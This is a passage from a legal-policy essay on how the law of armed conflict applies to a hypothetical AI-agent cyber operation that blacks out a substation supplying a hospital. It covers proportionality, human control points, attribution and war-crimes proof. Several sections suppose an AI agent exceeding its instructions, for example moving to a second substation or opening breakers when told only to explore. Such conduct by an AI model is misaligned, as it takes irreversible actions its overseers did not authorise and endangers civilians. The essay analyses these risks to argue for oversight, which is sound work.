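Courts have done little to narrow that margin. In 2011 a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the shelling of an apartment where Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, was believed to be. Twelve shells had been fired at the building, in a residential area, from about 25 kilometres away, and the chamber found the risk to civilians excessive. The appeals chamber rejected this analysis because the trial judges had not properly weighed the military advantage or made findings on the resulting damage and casualties. International criminal law is also more lenient than the treaty rule, because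 the war crime in the statute of the International Criminal Court requires "clearly" excessive harm.

Governments can set their own numerical limits. In its 2011 air campaign in Libya, NATO allowed only strikes that it expected to cause no civilian casualties. Under that rule, State A would have to abandon the operation with either estimate. But the rule was a political choice, stricter than the law required, so it doesn't show where the legal limit lies. Any general number would also be easy to misuse, because a commander might treat it as an allowance and stop asking whether the deaths were justified.

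Without a numerical limit, State A's lawyers can't say that six deaths are lawful and 11 are not. A reasonable commander might accept both tolls or neither, depending on whether cutting the power would let aircraft destroy a major target or only inconvenience a few officers. The advantage also carries less weight if the operation becomes less likely to succeed. If the command post acquired a generator in May, State A would expect more deaths and less benefit in June than in March.

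The estimate still matters, even though it doesn't decide the case. A commander who approved an attack expected to cause six deaths has not considered whether 11 would be acceptable. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, planning assumptions must remain valid until the attack takes place. That would rule out relying on the March figure in June, regardless of who is responsible for updating it.

### Hospitals, water, dams and nuclear plants

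Some objects have special protection, so decisions about them depend less on weighing military advantage against civilian harm. The parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical facilities at all times. State A's agent therefore couldn't switch off the hospital's own systems to put pressure on State B, however useful that might be. But State A plans to cut power to a command post, and the hospital loses electricity as a side effect. State A must assess that loss mainly under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

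According to Just Security, the Pentagon's manual generally excludes wounded soldiers and military hospitals from the proportionality assessment, although commanders must still take feasible precautions to protect them. The ICRC considers this exclusion untenable, and scholars disagree. The exclusion could greatly change the estimate, since many patients in a wartime hospital may be soldiers. If half of the 40 people on ventilators were wounded soldiers, an American planner following the manual could record three expected deaths in June instead of six.

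The parties also may not attack, destroy or disable objects that the population needs to survive, such as water supplies. In Article 54 of Additional Protocol I, this ban concerns acts meant to deny people those supplies, so it would clearly cover an agent sent to shut down a waterworks to make civilians leave. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a blackout that happened to stop the pumps. The ICRC's *When the lights go out* (2023) describes an electricity grid as a set of physically separate objects, such as power plants, substations and transmission lines, so a planner has to assess the status of each one. Supplying power to a waterworks doesn't automatically protect a substation, but the proportionality estimate must include any foreseeable disease or death that would result from attacking it.

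Kolb describes a water station outside Aleppo that supplied the city through aqueducts. He writes that even an "untalented commander" would know, or could find out, how much the city needed it. If an attack on a nearby military target were expected to cut off the city's water, Kolb would call the harm excessive.

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I generally prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even if they are military objectives, when the resulting release of water or radiation would cause severe civilian losses. As Gill summarises the exception, an attacker may target them only if they significantly support military operations and there is no other option. The rule would also cover code that opened a dam's gates. Sokolski (2025) argues in *A Case for Military Proportionality* that attacks on nuclear plants also often undermine the attacker's own war aims.

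Breaching a dam can cause both fast and slow harm. The breach of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in June 2023 flooded villages, displaced tens of thousands of people, and emptied a reservoir that supplied drinking water and irrigation. Kolb counts the flood as direct harm and the lost water supply as indirect harm, and thinks hardly any military advantage could justify the two together.

Attacking a substation can be dangerous because of what it is connected to. A nuclear plant needs electricity to cool its fuel even when its reactors are off, and it relies on diesel generators if the outside supply fails. An attack on a substation that feeds such a plant might not touch any protected building but could still create a risk far larger than the danger to 40 patients.

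State A could forbid its agent from accessing the computers of hospitals, waterworks, dams and nuclear plants, but this ban would not keep the agent out of the substation.

### Many small operations

Proportionality applies to each attack separately, so a series of operations can cause a great deal of harm even if every one passes the test. Kolb's example is the destruction of military satellites. Destroying one would add little to the debris already in orbit, and the harm would hardly be excessive. If an army destroyed many, the danger to civilian satellites would at some point become both foreseeable and likely enough to matter, though nobody can say exactly when.

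Harm from blackouts can add up faster than this because simultaneous blackouts draw on the same resources. Suppose State A's agents plan to cut power in 10 towns, each with a hospital and figures like those in the March estimate. Judged separately, the operations are expected to kill about six people each, or 60 in total. But if all the outages happen in the same week, spare generators and fuel run short and neighbouring hospitals can't take patients. If this raises the chance of a backup failure from 10% to 60% in every town, the expected deaths rise to about 11 per town, or 110 in total. The separate estimates would then miss about 50 deaths, even though each planner's arithmetic was correct.

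The law partly answers this question. If the 10 outages together open a route for aircraft, so that the advantage of each depends on the others, Gillard would treat them as one attack. State A's planners must then weigh the advantage of the whole campaign against all the deaths it causes, not just those in one town.

If the 10 command posts are unrelated, there are 10 attacks, and State A may weigh each one separately. Even then, a planner can't treat each town as if the others still had power. Gillard gives further damage to a water system more weight if earlier attacks have damaged it, and State A knows its own plans for the coming week. The estimate for each town should therefore be 11 deaths. But if 11 deaths are acceptable for each command post on its own, the proportionality rule doesn't forbid State A from accepting them 10 times.

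AI agents make this problem more pressing because a state can run many of them at once, each with its own approval and target. An officer who approves one outage may not know about nine others, and an agent told to work on one substation has no particular reason to look for them. Someone would need a current list of all planned outages, and of the hospitals, fuel depots and repair crews each would affect, before any officer could realistically estimate the effects on a single town.

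## When can a person still prevent the harm, and must someone approve each step?

A control point amounts to human control only if it meets two conditions. Someone must have the information that separates a lawful outcome from an unlawful one, such as whether the command post still draws power from the substation and whether the hospital's generator works. That person must also still be able to change the outcome. An up-to-date list of planned outages, or anything else State A might learn about the hospital, is therefore useful only to an officer who reads it while there is still time to stop an outage. An officer who sets the June date in April can still change the outcome, but nobody can yet know what state the hospital will be in by June. An officer who learns in July that the generator failed has the information too late to prevent the deaths.

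As the operation goes on, State A can learn more about the harm but can do less to prevent it. How much it can still prevent depends largely on the kind of code its people leave in the substation. The table assumes that they make a reasonable effort to learn about the harm.

| Control point | What State A's people can know | What they can still stop | Harm already fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and legal review | How the agent works, and that substations usually supply hospitals | Any method they find unacceptable | None |
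| 2. Authorisation | The state of the command post and the hospital in March | The whole operation | None |
| 3. Gaining access | What the substation's own files show | The whole operation | None, unless the agent breaks something |
| 4. Placing the code | Which breakers the code will open, and when | The whole operation, perhaps for the last time | None |
| 5. Trigger | The situation in June, if someone has checked | Everything if the code waits for a command, perhaps nothing if it has a date | None until the breakers open |
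| 6. Spread of effects | Who has lost power, and perhaps which generators have failed | Part of the harm, by ending the outage early | The first accidents, and patients whose equipment stops at once |
| 7. Repair | Which services are still failing | Some later deaths, through help with repairs and medical care | Deaths so far, and injuries that doctors can no longer treat |

### Before the power goes off

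The developers and lawyers who work on the agent before March know the least about the town, but they decide how much anyone can do later to prevent the harm. If they allow code that can't receive commands, nobody will be able to stop it in May.

The lawyers' main legal duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It is less clear what states outside the protocol must do, though the ICRC thinks they have a similar duty. The lawyers must consider the weapon's normal or expected use, but they don't have to foresee every misuse.

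A reviewer can't know about 40 particular ventilator patients, but can know that a tool for blacking out substations will normally cut off hospitals too, and can raise that problem. Tattersall and Copeland, two Australian military lawyers who contributed to the book by Liivoja and Väljataga, propose a nine-step review that starts with how the software works, including its safeguards and its interaction with human operators. A reviewer who followed it could reject any version that nobody can call back after launch.

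An AI agent is harder to review because it may not write the substation code until April. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, expects states to repeat the review when a weapon changes or "learns". *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses experience with cyber weapons, which also keep changing, as guidance on when a learning AI tool needs another review. For the substation, a good time for another review would be after the agent has written the code and before it leaves it in place. The lawyers could then assess a short program that opens certain breakers, which is much easier than assessing everything the agent might do.

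In March, State A can still stop everything. Article 57 of the protocol places the duties to verify the target and take feasible precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated that phrase in the 1970s, Switzerland and several others worried that it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations wanted one rule for all ranks, because junior officers sometimes have to make grave decisions in close combat. In a slow cyber operation, a junior officer may instead think there is nothing left to decide. A general approves the outage in March, and the technician who sends the command in June assumes that the general has accounted for the harm to the hospital. The general could prevent this by approving the operation on condition that someone re-estimates civilian harm before anyone triggers the outage.

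The agent takes most of its steps in April, when it moves through State B's networks. A person could approve each one, but most of these decisions, such as which password to try next, have nothing to do with the hospital. Approval would matter more when the agent copies a wiring diagram that shows a line to the hospital. Under *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, even operators who only carry out instructions must take appropriate steps if they learn that an attack would be unlawful. That rule works for a person who reads the diagram, but an agent can copy it without anyone noticing. State A should therefore instruct its agent to report any sign of a hospital or waterworks to the planners.

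State A may lose reliable access to the substation's systems once it has placed the code. Its people have to decide before then whether the code waits for a command or runs on a set date, and whether it only opens breakers or also damages equipment. Those choices determine what an officer can do in June and how quickly anyone can restore power.

None of the seven control points falls in May, when the hospital in the example loses its good generator and the estimate of deaths nearly doubles. The duty of constant care covers this gap. According to the Tallinn experts, it requires "situational awareness at all times", including after the preparations are complete. In one of their examples, the attackers have mapped a network and an operator monitors it while they wait for authorisation. Any material change in the target's cyber environment must be reported to the commander as soon as possible.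 State A would be in much the same position in May, but an operator who watches only the network would not see a truck take a generator away, so someone would also have to watch the town, for example through satellite images or sources on the ground.

The duty of constant care is vague, which weakens it. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, points out that the treaty doesn't define constant care and that the experts' advice to have technical specialists available hardly helps. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia called the related duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". A commander might plausibly claim to have met such a standard by reading a monthly report.

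For some states, constant care may be the only one of these duties that applies. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), the Dutch military scholars Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allies that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems and then severely harms civilians, but only one ally considers the operation an attack. An officer of the other ally who heard about the generator in May would be under much less legal pressure to act.

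If the outage is an attack, the duty to cancel or suspend it arises once it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful. Someone must be monitoring the attack to notice this, so this duty depends on the others. Jensen, one of the Tallinn experts, holds that attackers must keep applying the law until they launch. He accepts that some weapons, such as missiles and cannon shells, can't be called back after that. Horowitz and Scharre, whom he quotes, say this has been true since people first threw rocks at each other in anger.

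State A shouldn't be able to excuse itself in June by pointing out that it can no longer stop the code, because it could have written code that needed a command. State A might argue that code with a June date is like a rock already in the air. But a rock flies for a few seconds, and a hospital is unlikely to lose its generator in that time. A rock also can't be made to wait for a command before it lands.

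If the code does need a command, June is the easiest time to meet both conditions together. But the officer also needs the authority to refuse and enough time to ask about the hospital, and has neither if the order arrives ten minutes before an air raid.

### After the power fails

Most of the deaths can still be prevented when the breakers open. If State A ended the outage after one day instead of four, it would prevent 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 expected deaths in the town, at the hypothetical rate of 1.2 extra deaths a day.

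Whether State A can still prevent deaths at the hospital depends largely on when the backup power fails. If the old generator never starts, patients on ventilators are in danger almost immediately, and help from State A will probably come too late. If the generator runs for two days and then breaks down, restoring power after one day could save all ten patients who would otherwise die.

Whether State A can restore the power depends on what it did in April. If the code only opened breakers and the agent still has access, an operator may be able to close them again. American forces reportedly kept this option in Caracas. If the code wrecked the control devices, as in Ukraine in 2015, crews have to drive out to the substation. Even an attacker who wants to help may be unable to speed up the recovery much. In Düsseldorf, recovery was slow even after the criminals handed over the decryption key.

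It is unclear whether the law requires State A to help. If its code keeps reopening the breakers whenever crews close them, the attack is ongoing and the duty to suspend it should apply. If the code acted only once, State A could argue that the attack ended instantly, leaving nothing to suspend. The duty of constant care arguably still applies, because State A is conducting a military operation that depends on the power staying off.

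Margulies would go further and have states help repair collateral damage. He has in mind a software patch, which can often undo damage to computers quickly. Because enemies are unlikely to exchange software directly, he suggests a neutral intermediary modelled on the ICRC or Doctors Without Borders. He admits that repair is the least practicable of the precautions he proposes and departs furthest from existing law.

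There is also the military objection that instructions for repairing the substation would restore power to the command post as well. But State A could instead tell an intermediary which breaker feeds the hospital, so that engineers could reconnect that line alone. It could also say how long it expects the outage to last, so that the hospital could ration fuel or move patients. State B's engineers might distrust technical advice from the people who had just attacked them, so a warning about duration may be more useful than a patch. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle by then, because everyone in town knows the power is off.

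State B also has duties. Article 58 of the protocol requires the parties to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible, and in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) the ICRC asks states to separate military from civilian infrastructure where they can. State B has the best information about the hospital, and between April and June it could give the hospital more fuel and the command post its own power line, but it doesn't know about the code.

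### What Stuxnet's makers built in

People can also control an operation in advance by limiting what the code can do. Stuxnet, the best-known example, looked for particular Siemens software and for the equipment configuration of the Iranian enrichment plant, and it did not damage other computers it spread to. Its makers also programmed it to deactivate itself after 24 June 2012.

These limits worked well for their purpose, whereas NotPetya spread through companies around the world within hours. Some lawyers think Stuxnet would probably have complied with distinction and proportionality if there had been an armed conflict. But its target was unusually suitable for this approach because few people depended on the centrifuges for their daily needs. Limiting the damage to the centrifuges therefore also limited the harm to people.

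The same precautions would keep the substation code from harming any other machine in State B, but they would not protect the hospital. To do that, State A would need to know about a town that keeps changing after the code is in place, whereas Stuxnet's makers needed to know a great deal about one plant.

An expiry date only partly addresses delay. If the code expires on 30 June, State A can't hurt anyone in State B in September by forgetting about it. But the code could still run on any day before it expires, even if circumstances changed in May. Stuxnet's expiry date was a rather generous limit, since the code was discovered about two years earlier.

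State A could make the limit much tighter by having the approval expire as well as the code. For example, the code could run only if an officer had renewed permission within the past 14 days, with each renewal requiring a fresh check on the post and the hospital. The information behind the outage would then be at most about two weeks old, whereas an April estimate could be two months old by June. State A would lose some secrecy, since each renewal has to reach the code.

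Software can also test conditions by itself. IBM researchers demonstrated this with DeepLocker, experimental malware that stays inactive until it recognises a chosen target, for example by face, voice or location. Code in the substation could check the command post's power supply this way, but it couldn't easily check the hospital's generator, which isn't connected to the substation and may not be connected to any network.

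### Does it matter who decides?

Jensen thinks the debate about human control should start from whether an attack complies with the law, not from who or what applies it. He reads Article 57 clause by clause and concludes that it requires attackers to carry out an analysis but doesn't specify that a human mind must do it. Because states disagree about whether the law requires human judgement in selecting targets, he sees no existing rule that does. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that "there is nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Jensen would hold machines to the "best application possible" of the law, which might be better than people can manage.

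The ICRC holds that "those who plan or decide" must be people. Jensen disagrees, arguing that the phrase covers everyone from developers to senior commanders, so people remain answerable even if a machine selects the target.

Jensen's position is demanding for slow operations because he holds that every autonomous weapon, including a cyber weapon, must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to outside evidence or evidence it gathers itself. Code that only counts down to a date in June can do neither, so if it counts as an autonomous weapon, it fails his test whether or not human control is also required. State A's best reply would be that the attack began in April and could not be recalled after that, so the disagreement about when an attack begins matters here too.

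He is also right that a person adds little without information. A tired officer who knows nothing about the hospital is no safeguard, but an AI system that searched satellite images every day for changes might notice that the generator was gone. Whichever is better at this kind of check, the person or the AI system, should probably do it.

It is hard to tell whether a system complies with the law when the harm is slow and statistical. Investigators can usually find out if a machine misidentified a tank, but death records may never show that it predicted six deaths from a blackout when it should have predicted 11, because natural variation could hide the other five. The law judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect, so lawyers could examine the system's reasoning instead of the result. However, Pouw and Pijpers note that many AI systems offer little insight into how they reach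 their decisions. There is also no agreed answer to whether 11 deaths are excessive, so nobody can score a machine's answer as correct.

Hua goes further than Jensen and argues that requiring human approval before every attack could make things worse for civilians. Roff and Moyes fear that approvals at higher levels will rest on poor knowledge of the battlefield. Hua answers that a learning system could continuously feed new facts from the battlefield into the wider plan, without the delays and misunderstandings of a human chain of command. A person may also be unable to supervise a machine that has more information or works much faster. Hua argues that states should program such weapons to minimise civilian harm as far as they can.

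The substation operation would benefit from that kind of continuous updating in May. That is a reason to use AI to watch the town, but a weak argument against asking an officer in June, when the decision is not urgent. Hua's proposal also depends on what the system can measure. A system told to minimise civilian deaths would probably count people near the target quite well, but its data may not include an 80-year-old who dies at home two weeks after the power returns.

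### Control written into the code

In *Autonomous weapons and human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, the legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that operators control an autonomous weapon through its software and are not replaced by it. Because people write that software, he sees the choice as one between a decision that a person makes "live" and a decision process that a person defined earlier. He concludes that meaningful control may or may not require someone to approve or supervise the attack. The post does not represent the ICRC's official position.

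This accurately describes the dated version of the substation code. State A's people chose the breakers and the day, and no machine overruled them. But McFarland also says that control means using whatever measures are necessary to keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law. If State B closes the command post in May, the dated code no longer keeps the operation within those limits, and a human decision made in April is a poor substitute for one made in June.

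The idea fits an AI agent less well. A reader objected in the comments that programmers don't control what a machine learns later. The reply was that developers must restrict what the system can learn and verify the result as they would any other program. It didn't settle whether developers must foresee every change or only keep the behaviour within acceptable limits, or whether each new behaviour needs its own legal review. When an agent is built on a general-purpose model, nobody wrote the rules it uses to pick a route through a network. AI systems have reached real targets during security tests, which suggests that developers can't yet rely on such an agent to stay within the limits they describe to it.

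The claim that people can keep control through design is more convincing for the code than for the agent that writes it. If a person reads the finished program and limits what it can do, its design reflects that person's decisions. If nobody reads it, the only human decisions are the original instruction and the limits placed on the agent.

### Control that varies with the situation

A middle position asks for different degrees of human control in different situations. Its supporters reason from due diligence, meaning here the care a state must take to manage the risks of its actions. They would generally require real-time human control of autonomous cyber attacks, with one narrow exception. The exception applies only if the target is a military object that someone has validated beforehand, that the software can easily identify, and that has no connection to civilian infrastructure. The surroundings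 must also be so stable that planners can rule out harm to civilians with certainty, and the software must stop in case of doubt.

Stuxnet may come close to this exception, but the substation operation clearly falls outside it. The substation supplies 500,000 people, and conditions at the hospital change before the trigger. Somebody would therefore have to remain able to update the estimate of civilian harm and call off the attack. Of the three approaches, this one best protects the ventilator patients.

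The term "real-time" is a poor guide for slow harm. The breakers open in an instant, so an officer who watched them on a screen could say that a person was in control throughout the attack. Nobody needs to monitor the dormant code constantly for two months, either. The patients benefit if someone checks the facts shortly before the trigger and someone can respond during the four days that follow.

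The factors that decide how much control is necessary also conflict. Software that learns calls for more control than software that follows fixed instructions, and a changing environment calls for more than a static one. The agent in April learns as it goes but can do its work without hurting anyone, while the code in June follows fixed instructions and could kill people. A planner who considered only the software's complexity would supervise the agent closely and leave the code unsupervised. It would make sense to also consider how long ago a person last checked the facts.

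Supporters of this approach also accept that human control counts as a precaution only when it reduces the risk to civilians. That is a good answer to Jensen's complaint about valuing human control for its own sake. Having a person approve every password the agent tries would therefore not satisfy the duty if those approvals did not reduce the risk to the people who depend on the substation.

In July 2026 the ICRC asked states whether existing law gives enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber tools, or whether they should agree on further limits. It noted that some AI tools can now carry out complex tasks at every stage of a cyber operation, from studying a network to causing the final effect.

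### Speed, lost contact and deference

Military planners' most common practical objection to putting a person in charge of the trigger is that a person may act too slowly. State A has months, so speed matters only in particular situations. Suppose State B's security staff find the code in May and start to delete it. State A might have told its agent to cut the power at once if that happened, before the opportunity was lost. The outage would then come weeks early, without the June check and perhaps when the command post no longer mattered. If State A forbade this, it would lose one chance to silence one post. An officer who wants to keep the option should at least have decided beforehand that the outage would be lawful on any day it might happen, which will often be impossible.

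Losing contact with the code is a harder problem. State B may change its network so that State A can no longer reach the code, or State A's operators may avoid contact for fear of exposing it. Code set to act on a date will still work after contact is lost, which is why planners might prefer a date and also why a date is dangerous. If the code needs a command that can't reach it, the operation fails harmlessly. Because the law requires only feasible precautions, a commander could argue that a command channel was too risky. That argument would be stronger if the post were decisive for the campaign and the town had no hospital. In the substation example, a single command in June would involve little more exposure than the agent had already risked in April.

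People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Pouw and Pijpers think people usually stay involved while planning an operation, but that their oversight weakens during target selection, the attack itself and monitoring. In June, the agent might report that the hospital's generator works and recommend going ahead. An officer with ten minutes to review the recommendation will probably agree. That approval would satisfy a rule that a person must approve the trigger, even if the agent had relied on a maintenance record from March.

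Margulies suggests that states check one autonomous system's results against those of others. He compares relying on a single system to the Boeing 737 Max, where a faulty warning from one sensor pushed the aircraft's nose down and led to two crashes. For the substation, a second system using the same old record would make the same mistake, so the officer needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph of the generator building or an analyst who has followed the hospital since April. Requiring the officer to write down the expected number of deaths before seeing the agent's recommendation would also help.

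Requiring approval for every step could make this problem worse. If the agent takes 300 steps in April and an officer spends one minute on each, the approvals take five hours, and almost all of them concern files and passwords. After 300 harmless requests, the officer may approve requests out of habit. It would be much better for State A to spend those five hours finding out whether the hospital's generator is still there.

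## Who answers for harm that surfaces later?

An officer's name is on every approval, even one given out of habit, and anyone who wants to hold a person responsible for deaths in July may start with that name. State B would first have to establish who carried out the cyber operation (technical attribution) and that the conduct counts as the act of a state under the law of state responsibility (legal attribution). To claim compensation, it would also have to link the deaths to the outage. A criminal court would need to know what particular people in State A knew when they acted.

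### Finding out who did it

Investigators compare the servers, code and working methods in an attack with those from earlier cases. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes a growing view that this work depends partly on judgement and can't produce absolute certainty. Jain cites a scheme by the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan in which uncertainty is lowest about how an attack worked and highest about the questions that matter most to a court, who was behind it and why.

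A long delay between an intrusion and the harm it causes makes it more likely that evidence will be lost. Suppose that State B's electricity company keeps its network logs for 90 days. If the agent got in on 10 April, the record of how it entered is deleted on 9 July, perhaps two or three weeks after the outage, when crews may still be repairing the damage. If the company at first took the blackout for an equipment fault, nobody would have thought to save the logs.

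Code is also weak evidence of who used it, because attackers copy each other's tools and sometimes plant false clues. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of it matched North Korean hackers' tools, but the security firm Kaspersky found that someone had forged the match. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Other groups have more time to find and copy code that sits in a substation for two months.

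Analysts also look for human habits, such as working hours, favourite tools and spelling mistakes. They will probably learn less from those habits if many groups run the same AI agents. But an agent can produce a detailed record of its instructions and every approval. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) notes that digital technology can lengthen the chain between a person's conduct and the harm, but can also leave a retrievable trail of what each person did. In the substation example, however, most of that trail is on State A's computers.

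### Other causes of the same deaths

By July, State A could attribute the deaths to other causes, such as shelling, fuel shortages, hot weather or the patients' existing illnesses. In the worked example, 48 people would die in the town over four ordinary days. That number typically varies by about seven by chance, so death records couldn't reliably show that the blackout had killed five more people.

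Only some claims require proof that someone died. The Düsseldorf prosecutors had to show that a delay killed one particular patient, and they couldn't. The war crime of launching a disproportionate attack, as the ICC's member states have defined it, doesn't require any deaths. The attack only has to be one that would cause clearly excessive harm. The proportionality rule that binds states also depends on what the attacker should have expected. If State B had State A's planning files, it could therefore prove that the attack was unlawful without naming a victim, but it would need evidence of actual deaths to claim compensation for them.

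### How much proof is enough?

Governments largely set their own standard of proof when they accuse each other. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that international law doesn't require absolute certainty about who carried out a cyber operation, and that a state only has to act reasonably on the information it has. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that states have no legal duty to publish their evidence. American agencies often state a level of confidence, as they did with Volt Typhoon, but "high confidence" is an intelligence term, not a legal standard.

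International courts have generally required stronger proof. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain couldn't prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice accepted indirect evidence if it left no room for reasonable doubt. It held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about the mines and hadn't warned the ships. In 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence for such a grave charge, including evidence that the acts were Serbia's. A claim over a few deaths in a blackout would be less grave, but nobody knows what standard the court would apply.

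Some legal scholars propose that accusations of cyber attacks between states need only a preponderance of evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. A criminal court, however, must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Writers often equate this with 90–95% certainty, but Jain argues that it is much looser in practice, citing research in which juries often convicted when they thought the probability of guilt was between 50% and 75%.

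ICC judges also disagree about how to apply the standard. Some test each piece of evidence separately and discard the weak ones, while others weigh all of it together. This could decide a case about a slow cyber operation, where prosecutors might have a rented server, some familiar code and an intercepted message, none of them convincing alone. A flexible standard also has dangers for defendants. Jain cites a review of trials at three international tribunals in which judges relied heavily on a defendant's membership of an organisation. Membership of State A's cyber unit would show very little about who approved the outage.

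### When the operation is the state's own act

The main rules on legal attribution are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including armed forces and intelligence agencies, is the state's own.

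Article 7 covers state organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the Caire case, Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a French national, then took him to their barracks and later killed him. They had no orders to do this, but the killing was attributable to Mexico because they had worn uniforms and used army premises.

In the book that Liivoja and Väljataga edited, Haataja applies the same rules to autonomous software. A state is responsible when an official with apparent state authority uses the tool, even if the tool doesn't behave as its programmers expected. If State A's AI agent moved on to a second substation against its instructions, State A would still be responsible for that blackout. Haataja makes an exception for an official who uses the software for purely private ends, such as disrupting a competitor of the family business. Even then, he thinks the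 act would probably look official if it came from servers that investigators associate with the state.

So a military's AI agent creates no new gap in legal attribution. It can still be hard to show that the state broke a rule, because some rules depend on what people knew or expected. If State A reasonably expected six deaths and reasonably judged them acceptable, it may have complied with the rule of proportionality even though 11 people died. If it did comply, the outage would still be State A's act, but State A would owe the families nothing under this law.

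### States that act through others

State A might prefer to use a criminal group or a private company. Under Article 8, a private group's conduct is attributable to a state only if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but the court didn't attribute their abuses to it because it hadn't had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The court confirmed this test in the Bosnian case and rejected the looser "overall control" test that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used.

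For a state to have effective control of a cyber operation, the Tallinn experts would require it to determine how that specific operation runs. Supplying malware to a group that later uses it is not enough, but a state that directs a software company in hiding an attack inside an update would probably meet this test.

Haataja sees no difference when the proxy uses an autonomous tool. In his view, the state's instructions pass into the tool's programming, so effects that nobody foresaw remain attributable if they were incidental to the mission. He also thinks a state can keep effective control of an operation in a closed network that nobody can reach, if it controlled the group when the group programmed and released the software. For the substation, the question would be whether State A controlled the group in April, even if it had lost touch with the group by June.

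That reasoning works well if State A told the group to black out the substation, but less well if State A gave a criminal group an AI agent and the group chose the target. A state that wanted rebels to attack a power grid in the 1980s would have had to train them, supply diagrams and perhaps help plan the raid, all of which would be evidence of control. An agent that plans the intrusion itself makes much of this help unnecessary, so State A could get the same result with less of the involvement that the legal test requires.

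State A might still be responsible for its own part. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras, even though it wasn't responsible for everything they did. Supplying an agent built to attack power grids could be unlawful for similar reasons.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for a group's conduct afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it. Praise isn't enough, and Haataja notes that comments by American officials in news reports about Stuxnet wouldn't have qualified. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* points out that members of the group can be guilty of war crimes even if no one proves a link to a state.

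### What a war crimes prosecutor would have to prove

In December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office published its policy on crimes that people commit or assist by cyber means. Under the policy, the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, applies to crimes committed with a computer just as it does to those committed with a gun. According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025), the court can try only natural persons, so it couldn't try State A, the agent or the company that built the AI model. But the office may notify a company's staff of their alleged involvement, which would make it harder for them to plead ignorance later.

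Wilmshurst and colleagues report that the office considers both direct and indirect effects when deciding what counts as an attack, so deaths in a hospital that has lost power could qualify. If an object has both civilian and military uses, and the attacker could technically have isolated the military target but intentionally declined to, the office may prosecute the operation as an attack on civilians. In the substation case, if the agent's diagrams showed a separate line to the command post and an officer ordered the agent to cut off the whole town anyway, the officer could face that charge.

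Without such evidence, the most natural charge would be launching a disproportionate attack. The Rome Statute requires an intentional attack "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" civilian harm that is clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage. This is much harder to prove than a breach of the ordinary proportionality rule, which a state can break if its planners fail to foresee harm they should have foreseen.

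Knowledge under the statute normally means awareness that something will happen in the ordinary course of events, and ICC judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty. That standard is easier to meet for a bomb in a crowded market than for a blackout. In the worked example, the outage would kill about five people in the town on average. If the number varies randomly around that average, the chance that nobody in the town dies is below 1%, so a planner who trusted the estimate could be virtually certain of some deaths. With the lower death rate from Spain, the chance of no deaths rises to about 30%.

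A prosecutor would have difficulty showing that an officer knew the hospital patients would die, because even in June their backup power has only a 60% chance of failing, which is far from virtual certainty. The number of deaths that the officer can be shown to have known about in advance therefore stays at about five from March to June, although the total that counts for proportionality nearly doubles. Judges haven't applied the statute to a case like this, and they might interpret it less strictly. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo, it considered it enough that an attacker knew of circumstances that would lead one to expect excessive casualties.

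The ICC's definition of the crime also requires that the defendant judged the harm to be excessive. An officer who expected 11 deaths and sincerely considered them acceptable would therefore be very hard to convict.

Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, better describes an officer who heard that the generator might be gone and sent the command without checking. In the Galić case, the tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for the war crime of attacking civilians under customary law. ICC judges have held that the Rome Statute's general rule on intent and knowledge excludes recklessness. A national court might convict an officer whom the ICC would have to acquit, but only if it considered the outage an attack on the town's civilians rather than an attack on the command post with side effects.

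AI makes it harder to prove what someone knew. Wilmshurst and colleagues imagine an operator who receives a list of networks that an AI system has labeled as military, has little time to approve it and can't check how the system reached its conclusions. If one of the networks turns out to be civilian, they think the operator is unlikely to be guilty. They also ask whether an operation counts as an "attack" if a system starts it by itself. If State A's agent opened the breakers in April when its orders were only to explore, perhaps nobody intentionally launched an attack.

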